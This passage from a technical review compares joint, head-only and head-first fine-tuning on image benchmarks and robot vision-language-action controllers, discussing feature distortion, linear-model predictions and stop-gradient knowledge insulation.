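| | Head-first | 89.9 | 79.9 | 0.92 |
| Living-17 | Joint | 95.2 | 71.7 | 0.78 |
| | Head-only | 95.2 | 81.2 | 1 |
| | Head-first | 96.4 | 82.6 | 0.99 |

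The results on DomainNet and Living-17 agree with the earlier ones, but those on CIFAR-10 do not. The CIFAR-10 out-of-distribution column averages the results on STL and CIFAR-10.1. In Kumar and colleagues' figures, that average is 87.4% for joint training and 92.1% for head-first training. Joint training scored almost the same in both papers, but head-first training lost its lead. Trivedi and colleagues report that head-first training gave acceptable results on the other two collections only with very small learning rates (0.0000003 and 0.00001) and frozen batch-normalisation weights. The method is evidently sensitive to how the joint phase is run.

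The tests also measured accuracy on corrupted images, resistance to tiny adversarial changes, calibration and the ability to flag unfamiliar images. No method was best at all of them. On CIFAR-10, joint training classified 74.3% of images with common corruptions correctly, against 69.2% for head-first training. Joint training also separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones almost perfectly, while head-first training did only moderately better than chance.

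Trivedi and colleagues think that part of the damage comes from simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the easiest feature that works. To test this, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit. The picture determined the label, but the digit also matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They tested on STL pictures joined to random digits, so a classifier had to use the picture to label them correctly.

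| Digit matches label in training | Joint | Head-only | Head-first | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60.2 | 79.1 | 84.2 | 18.2 |
| 99% | 36.3 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 27.0 | 77.0 | 75.5 | 10.6 |

Joint training lost most of what pretraining had supplied and learned to read the digit instead. The linear model describes the last row fairly well. When a picture and its digit always occur together, no training example shows what happens if one changes without the other, so that direction is roughly outside the span of the training data. In the first row, 5% of the examples do show such a change, and a linear model trained to an exact fit would get that direction right. Joint training still got 40% of the pictures wrong, so a preference for easy features, which the linear model lacks, seems to contribute.

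Trivedi and colleagues changed only the head phase, for example by training the head to keep its predictions under small perturbations of the features. After the usual joint phase on CIFAR-10, out-of-distribution accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for the standard head phase, and accuracy on corrupted images was 74.4%, compared with 69.2%. CKA was almost the same in both cases (0.784 and 0.785). Joint training from different heads can therefore change the features by similar amounts and still produce models of different quality. The gains were small on DomainNet and absent on Living-17.

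### Newer networks

Frozen features have improved a good deal since 2022. For example, *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a linear classifier on the frozen features of its vision model, which learned without labels, beats one on its predecessor's features by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual positions. Kumar and colleagues expected the out-of-distribution gap between head-only and joint training to grow as features improved.

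Joint training, or ordinary fine-tuning, still makes strong networks much less robust to distribution shift. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that a CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger version of the 2022 network, reached 84.7% on ImageNet after ordinary fine-tuning and averaged 65.2% over four shifted versions of ImageNet. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones raised these figures to 86.1% and 75.8%. For SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, ordinary fine-tuning gave 82.8% on ImageNet and 60.5% on the shifted versions, while weight averaging gave 84.8% and 72.8%. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reaches the same conclusion with a benchmark that fine-tunes a model on one shifted version of ImageNet and tests it on the others.

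The new output layer's performance also depends on which features it uses. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds that the middle layers of vision Transformers give better features than the last layers when the new images differ from the pretraining data.

Results for head-first training are mixed. In *FACT*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small vision Transformer on a fraction of the labelled images and tested it on images of the same kind.

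| Task and share of images with labels | Joint | Head-only | Head-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 with rare classes, 5% | 46.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-100 with rare classes, 30% | 80.0 | 77.1 | 81.8 |
| Aircraft models, 20% | 33.9 | 27.3 | 37.6 |
| Aircraft models, 30% | 47.3 | 33.2 | 47.9 |
| Car models, 5% | 6.8 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Car models, 20% | 35.4 | 16.5 | 32.9 |
| Car models, 30% | 51.9 | 23.6 | 48.9 |

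Head-first training did better in most cases, but joint training did better at classifying car models once there were enough labels. General features are poor at telling one make of car from another, so changing them does less harm. Joint training also ran for 300 passes through the data, compared with 50 for the other methods.

*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (Tan, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calls head-first training "generally ineffective" for large vision Transformers with few labels. The claim is based on breast-tissue images, where updating the whole network often hurt even after fitting the head. A weakness of the comparison is that every method used the same learning rate, whereas Kumar and colleagues found it normal to use rates about a hundred times higher for a head than for a whole network. With the shared rate,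 joint training of DINOv2 on a collection of textures reached 15.6% with all the labels, against 79.0% for head-only training. Even the head-only results are erratic. For CLIP on DomainNet, they fall from 92.3% with 5% of the labels to 50.4% with 10%, though more data shouldn't cause such a drop.

*BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) reports the clearest failure of head-first training. Pogoncheff and Beyeler trained networks of three architectures to withstand blur, noise and other corruptions on a simple dataset, then fine-tuned them on clean images from a harder one and tested whether the resistance survived. When the simple dataset was CIFAR-10, head-first training did worse than joint training in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. When the networks moved from CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet, head-first training did better in all three comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.9 points.

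Several recent papers report that joint training failed and attribute the failure to feature distortion without testing a remedy. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026), which uses recordings of brain activity rather than images, acknowledges this. Joint training did worse than a frozen network with a new head in 28 of 109 conditions. It lowered accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions for one pretrained model and raised it in 19 of 25 for another, so the pretraining seems to matter as much as the method. In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), joint training on 5,123 images to find edited regions was unstable for two sizes of network, and the paper suggests that it may have overwritten what the networks learned in pretraining. An unsuitable learning rate could cause the same instability. *STRADAViT* (2026), on radio-astronomy images,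 trained the head ten times faster than the rest and still got an unstable result for one DINOv2 network, which the paper attributes to the shared training recipe.

A good starting head doesn't always prevent the damage, either. *LIFT+* (2025) studies datasets in which some classes have very few images. Even with an initialised classifier and a loss that gave rare classes more weight, joint training improved the common classes but harmed the rare ones so much that overall accuracy was lower than when only the classifier was trained.

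Head-first training may be more likely to hurt when head-only accuracy is far below that of joint training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Pogoncheff and Beyeler, the gap was 13 to 40 points, and head-first training hurt. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the gap was within two points, and head-first training helped. On car models, where joint training won with 20% and 30% of the labels, head-only training was 19 and 28 points behind. This pattern comes from only a few papers, and no one has tested it as a rule. CIFAR-10.1 is an exception, because head-only training was almost ten points behind joint training but head-first training still came out ahead.

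## New heads on large language and robot models

Fine-tuning a large language model usually doesn't add a new head. Instruction tuning, for example, trains the model on requests paired with good answers. The model still predicts the next piece of text, as it did in pretraining, so it keeps its pretrained output layer. In the linear model, this corresponds to a head that starts near a good value, so the head misalignment is small and the case against joint training is weak.

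A model needs a new head when it has to output something other than text. A classifier needs one score per category. A reward model needs a single score for how much people would like an answer. Some kinds of reinforcement learning use a value estimator, which predicts how much more reward the model will get from the current point in its answer onward. Many robot controllers need a head that outputs movements.

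Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same request, one of which people preferred. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so in the linear model the difference between the two inputs serves as the training input. Anything that the two answers in every pair share, such as the request, cancels out, which leaves it off-span and open to distortion. Because the loss is a form of cross-entropy, fitting the head first reduces the movement of the features but doesn't stop it.

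A value head's target changes during training, because the expected reward changes as the model improves. Suppose the head in the worked example starts from its fitted value for the label 0.6, and the whole target then rises by 10%. The new label is 0.66 and the correct off-span value is 0.495. Joint training predicts an off-span value of 0.473 (4% too low) from the fitted head and 0.386 (22% too low) from a zero head. So in the linear model, a warm-up still helps when the target drifts a little. If the value head shares its features with the model that writes the answers, any distortion of those features affects the answers too.

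Robot controllers are a useful test of these ideas, because developers can build the same controller with a new head or without one.

### Robot controllers with and without a new head

A vision-language-action model is a robot controller that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Its backbone is a network pretrained on pictures and text.

One design keeps the old output layer. The FAST method compresses a short sequence of movements, much as JPEG compresses a picture, and writes the result as tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. The model can then predict movements the same way it predicts text, but it has to produce the tokens one after another. According to *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), this takes about 750 milliseconds for one second of movement on a fast graphics card,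 which limits the controller to about 1.3 decisions per second.

The other design adds an action expert, a smaller network that starts from random weights and takes the backbone's internal signals as input. π₀, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, works this way and makes about ten decisions per second. Its expert learns by flow matching. Training mixes the correct movements with random noise, and the expert learns to predict the difference between the two. In use, the expert turns pure noise into movements in a few steps.

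The faster design learned more slowly and followed instructions less well. When Driess and colleagues told a robot running π₀ to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead. On a table-clearing task, π₀ needed 7.5 times as many training steps as their method, while the version that used FAST tokens learned about as quickly as theirs. The new head may not be the only cause, because the two designs also use different losses.

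### Knowledge insulation

Driess and colleagues call their remedy knowledge insulation. The action expert gets information from the backbone through attention layers, which compare the expert's queries with the backbone's keys and return a weighted average of the backbone's values. Knowledge insulation puts a stop-gradient on those keys and values, so the expert still receives the same signals, but its errors update only its own weights.

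A backbone that gets no training signal from the expert needs another way to learn about robots. When Driess and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only the expert, the success rate was 0%, which they attribute to the lack of robot data in pretraining. Their method therefore trains the backbone to predict the same movements, encoded as FAST tokens, through its old output layer. It also keeps training the backbone on image and text tasks such as writing captions and locating objects. An attention mask hides the two versions of the movements from each other, so neither part can copy the answer. In use, only the expert produces movements, so the controller stays fast.

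A second head is enough to represent this in the linear model. Let the columns of U be the weights of the old output layer, and let G play the role of g for its errors. When both heads train the features,

dB/dt = −2(vgᵀ + UGᵀ).

The stop-gradient removes the term vgᵀ and changes the conserved quantity from vvᵀ + UUᵀ − BBᵀ to UUᵀ − BBᵀ, so the new head can grow without stretching the features. If the old output layer has nothing to learn, G is zero and the method reduces to head-only training.

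Suppose an old task also uses the worked example's pretrained feature, (0.8, 0.6), with a head of 1. The old task's correct values are 0.8 at (1, 0) and 0.6 at (0, 1). The new head starts at zero, and the new task has one training example, (1, 0) with label 0.6.

| What trains the feature | New task at (0, 1), correct value 0.45 | Old task at (1, 0), correct value 0.80 | Old task at (0, 1), correct value 0.60 |
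|---|---|---|---|
| New head only | 0.360 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Both heads, old-task data at (1, 0) | 0.394 | 0.800 | 0.525 |
| Both heads, old-task data at (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.450 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Old head only (gradient blocked) | 0.450 | 0.800 | 0.600 |

Training on old-task data at (1, 0) alone preserves the old task there but shifts some of the error to (0, 1). With old-task data in both directions, the feature keeps its correct direction and the model gets both tasks right without the block. The linear model therefore predicts that the block is unnecessary if the backbone keeps training on its old tasks with broad enough data.

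The robot experiments support the same conclusion. In one task, the robot had to put household items into a drawer in a kitchen that was not in the training data. Blocking the gradient gave the best results, and a version trained with neither the block nor the picture-and-text data had trouble following instructions. On other tasks, the unblocked version followed instructions well when it was trained with that data. The picture-and-text data mattered most when the robot had to handle objects it had never seen.

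The quality of the substitute signal matters. When Driess and colleagues replaced FAST with a cruder method that gives each number its own token, the result was worse, though still better than training with the expert alone.

The evidence from standard benchmarks is weaker. On DROID, a set of real tabletop tasks, knowledge insulation scored 0.55, π₀ 0.49 and the FAST version 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for a single robot arm, the method did best on the 90-task collection, with 96.0%. On the long tasks it reached 85.8%, compared with 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, a controller that predicts all its movements in parallel. Training on both versions of the movements increases the computation for each step by about 20%.

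### Two ablations with opposite results

Two studies from 2026 compared training with and without a stop-gradient on LIBERO, and they disagree about whether it helps.

In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a head to a controller that already had an action expert. The new head predicts a heatmap of where the gripper will next touch something. Another layer, the bridge, feeds the head's internal signals to the action expert. The table gives success rates in percent.

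| Version | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra head | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.6 | 85.2 | 93.1 |
| Extra head, gradient not blocked | 100.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| Extra head, gradient blocked, best bridge | 98.8 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 91.4 | 96.2 |

The unblocked head lowered the average score by 7.6 points, and most of the drop came from the Goal tasks, which depend most on the instruction. The 10.7-point difference between the last two rows does not isolate the effect of the block, because the unblocked result comes from a preliminary configuration, and blocked heads with other bridges averaged between 93.6% and 95.8%. Each version also had only one training run. Still, the 28.6-point drop on the Goal tasks is far larger than chance would produce in 500 trials.

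Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with VLAFlow, a framework for comparing ways to train controllers. They trained a backbone and an action expert on about 5,000 hours of robot data, then fine-tuned them on LIBERO. During the first stage, the backbone also learned to describe movements in words, such as "move forward 12 cm". Blocking the action expert's gradient lowered success on LIBERO from 97.2% to 96.3%. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, wording and other conditions, success without further training fell from 72.3% to 45.8%.

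| | An and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Driess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the blocked head predicts | where the gripper will touch | the movements | the movements |
| What still trains the backbone | the full movement loss | a text description of the movements, in the first stage only | FAST tokens, plus picture-and-text data |
| Length of training | 20,000 steps | up to 200,000 steps, then up to 100,000 on LIBERO | varies by task |
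| Effect of the block | large gain | small loss on LIBERO, large loss on LIBERO-Plus | gain in following instructions |

The main difference is that the block removes only a side task in An and colleagues' controller, where the action expert still trains the backbone on the task itself, while in VLAFlow it removes the main training signal. The text that remains in VLAFlow is a coarse substitute. It adds up 16 steps of movement, which discards the timing within the sequence, and rounds rotations to 5 degrees. FAST tokens keep much more of that detail.

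Xia and colleagues gave the text loss a weight of only 0.1, but this is unlikely to explain the failure. With the block on, only the text loss trains the backbone, and their optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient.

Fine-tuning may matter more. Xia and colleagues turned off the text loss at that stage and do not say whether the gradient stayed blocked. If it did, the backbone learned nothing from LIBERO. If it didn't, the result is hard to reconcile with another of their runs, in which the backbone stayed frozen throughout the first stage and the controller reached 74.9% on LIBERO-Plus. The blocked run differs from that one in its text loss, which would then have to account for a 29-point drop. Either way, the result is weak evidence on whether a random head's gradient is harmful.

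### A separate stage for the new head

A stop-gradient can also be temporary. Tu, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *SG-VLA*, trained a controller for simulated household tasks. Its backbone predicted movements as tokens, and three extra heads predicted whether the gripper held an object, the joint positions and the robot's location.

Without the extra heads, the average success rate was 0.60. Training the extra heads and the backbone together from the start lowered it to 0.51. In the third version, a stop-gradient kept the extra heads' training from changing the backbone for the first three of ten passes through the data, while the backbone kept learning to predict movements. Training then continued without the stop-gradient for the other seven passes, and the success rate was 0.73.

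Tu and colleagues ran 30 trials per task, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.04. The drop to 0.51 is only about two standard errors, while the gap between 0.51 and 0.73 is more than five. They did not test a version with the block on throughout, so it is unclear how much the joint stage contributed.

Tu and colleagues also added a flow-matching action expert. It failed to learn alongside the other parts even behind a stop-gradient, so they trained it afterwards on the frozen backbone. Average success was 0.69, compared with 0.73 with tokens. The expert was better at picking up objects (0.27 against 0.13) but worse at opening drawers (0.60 against 0.77). Freezing the backbone worked here but gave 0% success in Driess and colleagues' experiments, probably because Tu and colleagues' backbone had already learned to predict the robot's movements.

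The VLAFlow run with the frozen backbone is also a form of head-first training, because it trained only the action expert on the robot data, then all the weights on the target task. The table compares this run, in percent, with joint training on the same robot data. The WidowX and RT-1 tests use two other simulated robots.

| Test | Joint training throughout | Expert first |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.5 | 97.2 |
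| LIBERO-Plus | 68.8 | 74.9 |
| WidowX | 65.9 | 54.4 |
| RT-1, visual matching | 68.2 | 72.7 |
| RT-1, visual augmentation | 55.5 | 66.0 |

The first two rows show the same pattern that Kumar and colleagues found with images, with almost no difference under familiar conditions and an advantage for head-first training under changed ones. Most of the advantage on LIBERO-Plus came from a few kinds of change. With noisy camera images, success was 81.9% for expert-first training and 57.4% for joint training, but when objects were in new places, joint training did better, with 86.7% against 78.0%. WidowX is a clear exception, because expert-first training did worse there than no training on the robot data, which gave 59.6%.

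Freezing only part of the backbone can help too. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that freezing the vision layers and the lower half of the language layers during robot pretraining, then unfreezing them for fine-tuning, added 3.7 points on LIBERO-Plus and 3.4 points on a two-armed robot.

Skipping the head stage can greatly reduce a robot model's success rate. In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026) usually trained the head on DROID's robot data with the backbone frozen, then trained everything on LIBERO. Without the head stage, success on LIBERO-Plus fell from 77.4% to 55.8% for a flow-matching head, but only from 79.0% to 76.9% for a simple head that reads the backbone's final signals directly. Skipping the head stage also removed the DROID data, so these drops reflect both the change in training order and the smaller amount of data.

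### Heads copied from the backbone

Building the head from pretrained parts also avoids a random start. Sun and colleagues copied the last four layers of the language backbone into the action head and compared it with a randomly initialised head of the same structure. When the head learned to minimise the absolute error of its movements, copying the layers raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 72.7% to 79.8%. With four passes through the head instead of one, copying them raised success from 74.8% to 79.6%.

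They report an advantage in all ten matched comparisons of this kind. With about 1,000 trials, each result has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and repeated training runs of two of the models varied by a similar amount. On a second benchmark, the copied start gained 7.3 points, which is about one standard error with only 96 trials per model.

With the copied initialization, the flow-matching head's success rate fell from 77.4% to 75.2%. That comparison also changed the type of layer in the head, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the initialization.

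Sun and colleagues suggest that a random head has to learn to read the backbone while it learns to act. Consistent with this, the copied head gave an average of 0.233 of its attention to the instruction, against 0.055 for the random head. The simple head, which has less to learn about reading the backbone because it takes in the final signals directly, reached 79.0% from a random start. Sun and colleagues present their explanation as an interpretation because they changed only the head's starting weights and did not separately vary the fit between head and backbone.

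The result conflicts with the two-layer linear model. All these heads went through a head-only stage before joint training. In the linear model, that stage has a single best solution, so a fully fitted head does not depend on its initialization. Here, initialization still changed the final result by seven points.

The likely reason is the size of the head. The linear head has far fewer weights than equations to satisfy, but Sun and colleagues' head has about 350 million and is itself overparameterised, so it probably keeps part of its starting weights, as the one-layer model does. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the copied head's similarity to the backbone fell only from 0.88 to 0.76 during fine-tuning, while the random head's stayed between 0.24 and 0.27.

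Enlarging the head from the smallest size to the standard one added 9.4 points when the head was copied and 3.1 when it was random. Initialization matters more for a larger head, possibly because a larger head leaves more directions undetermined.

### Predictions, loose fits and misfits

The linear model predicts that an untrained head can spoil features that already suit the task, and that fitting the head first reduces the damage. The results of Tu and colleagues match both predictions. The model also predicts that a frozen or fully blocked backbone will fail when the pretrained features lack something the task needs, as Driess and colleagues' did. Developers can't use the model to determine in advance whether the features have what the task needs, and the WidowX result shows that the answer can differ between robots even with the same backbone.

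Other results are compatible with the linear model, but it did not predict them. In An and colleagues' experiment, the damage was mainly to instruction following. This could be because the picture alone often shows what to do in the training examples, so the data does little to preserve the use of language. But the linear model does not represent language or vision, and damage to some other ability would have fitted it equally well.

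In *Beyond Data Scaling*, a backbone pretrained with one type of action head did well when fine-tuned with a new head of the same type, but poorly with two other types, which the paper describes as over-specialisation. The linear model has a weak version of this. Since BBᵀ = I + vvᵀ, joint training from a zero head stretches the features along the direction that the head uses. But a new linear head can always undo the stretching, so the model doesn't explain the large failures. The paper's remedy is to pretrain the backbone with three types of head at once, so that it can't adapt to only one.

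The results for the bridge in An and colleagues' controller are harder to reconcile with the theory. An and colleagues tried starting the bridge at zero, so that the extra head had no influence at first, and starting it with random weights. The random start made the initial movement loss about ten times larger, and gradients from that loss reached the backbone. According to Ren and colleagues, a larger initial error should move the features further and put them at greater risk. Yet the random start did better with both bridge designs, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

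The linear model explains why the zero start achieved so little. A weight that starts at zero grows only while there is error left to reduce, and the action expert could remove the error using the signals it already had. The bridge stayed at a few percent of the size of the main path, and switching it off after training made no clear difference.

This mismatch does not refute the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, because the theorem concerns test data outside the training span, while LIBERO tests the controller under conditions close to those of training. An and colleagues did not compare the two initializations under changed conditions such as those in LIBERO-Plus, where the theory predicts that random initialization does more harm.
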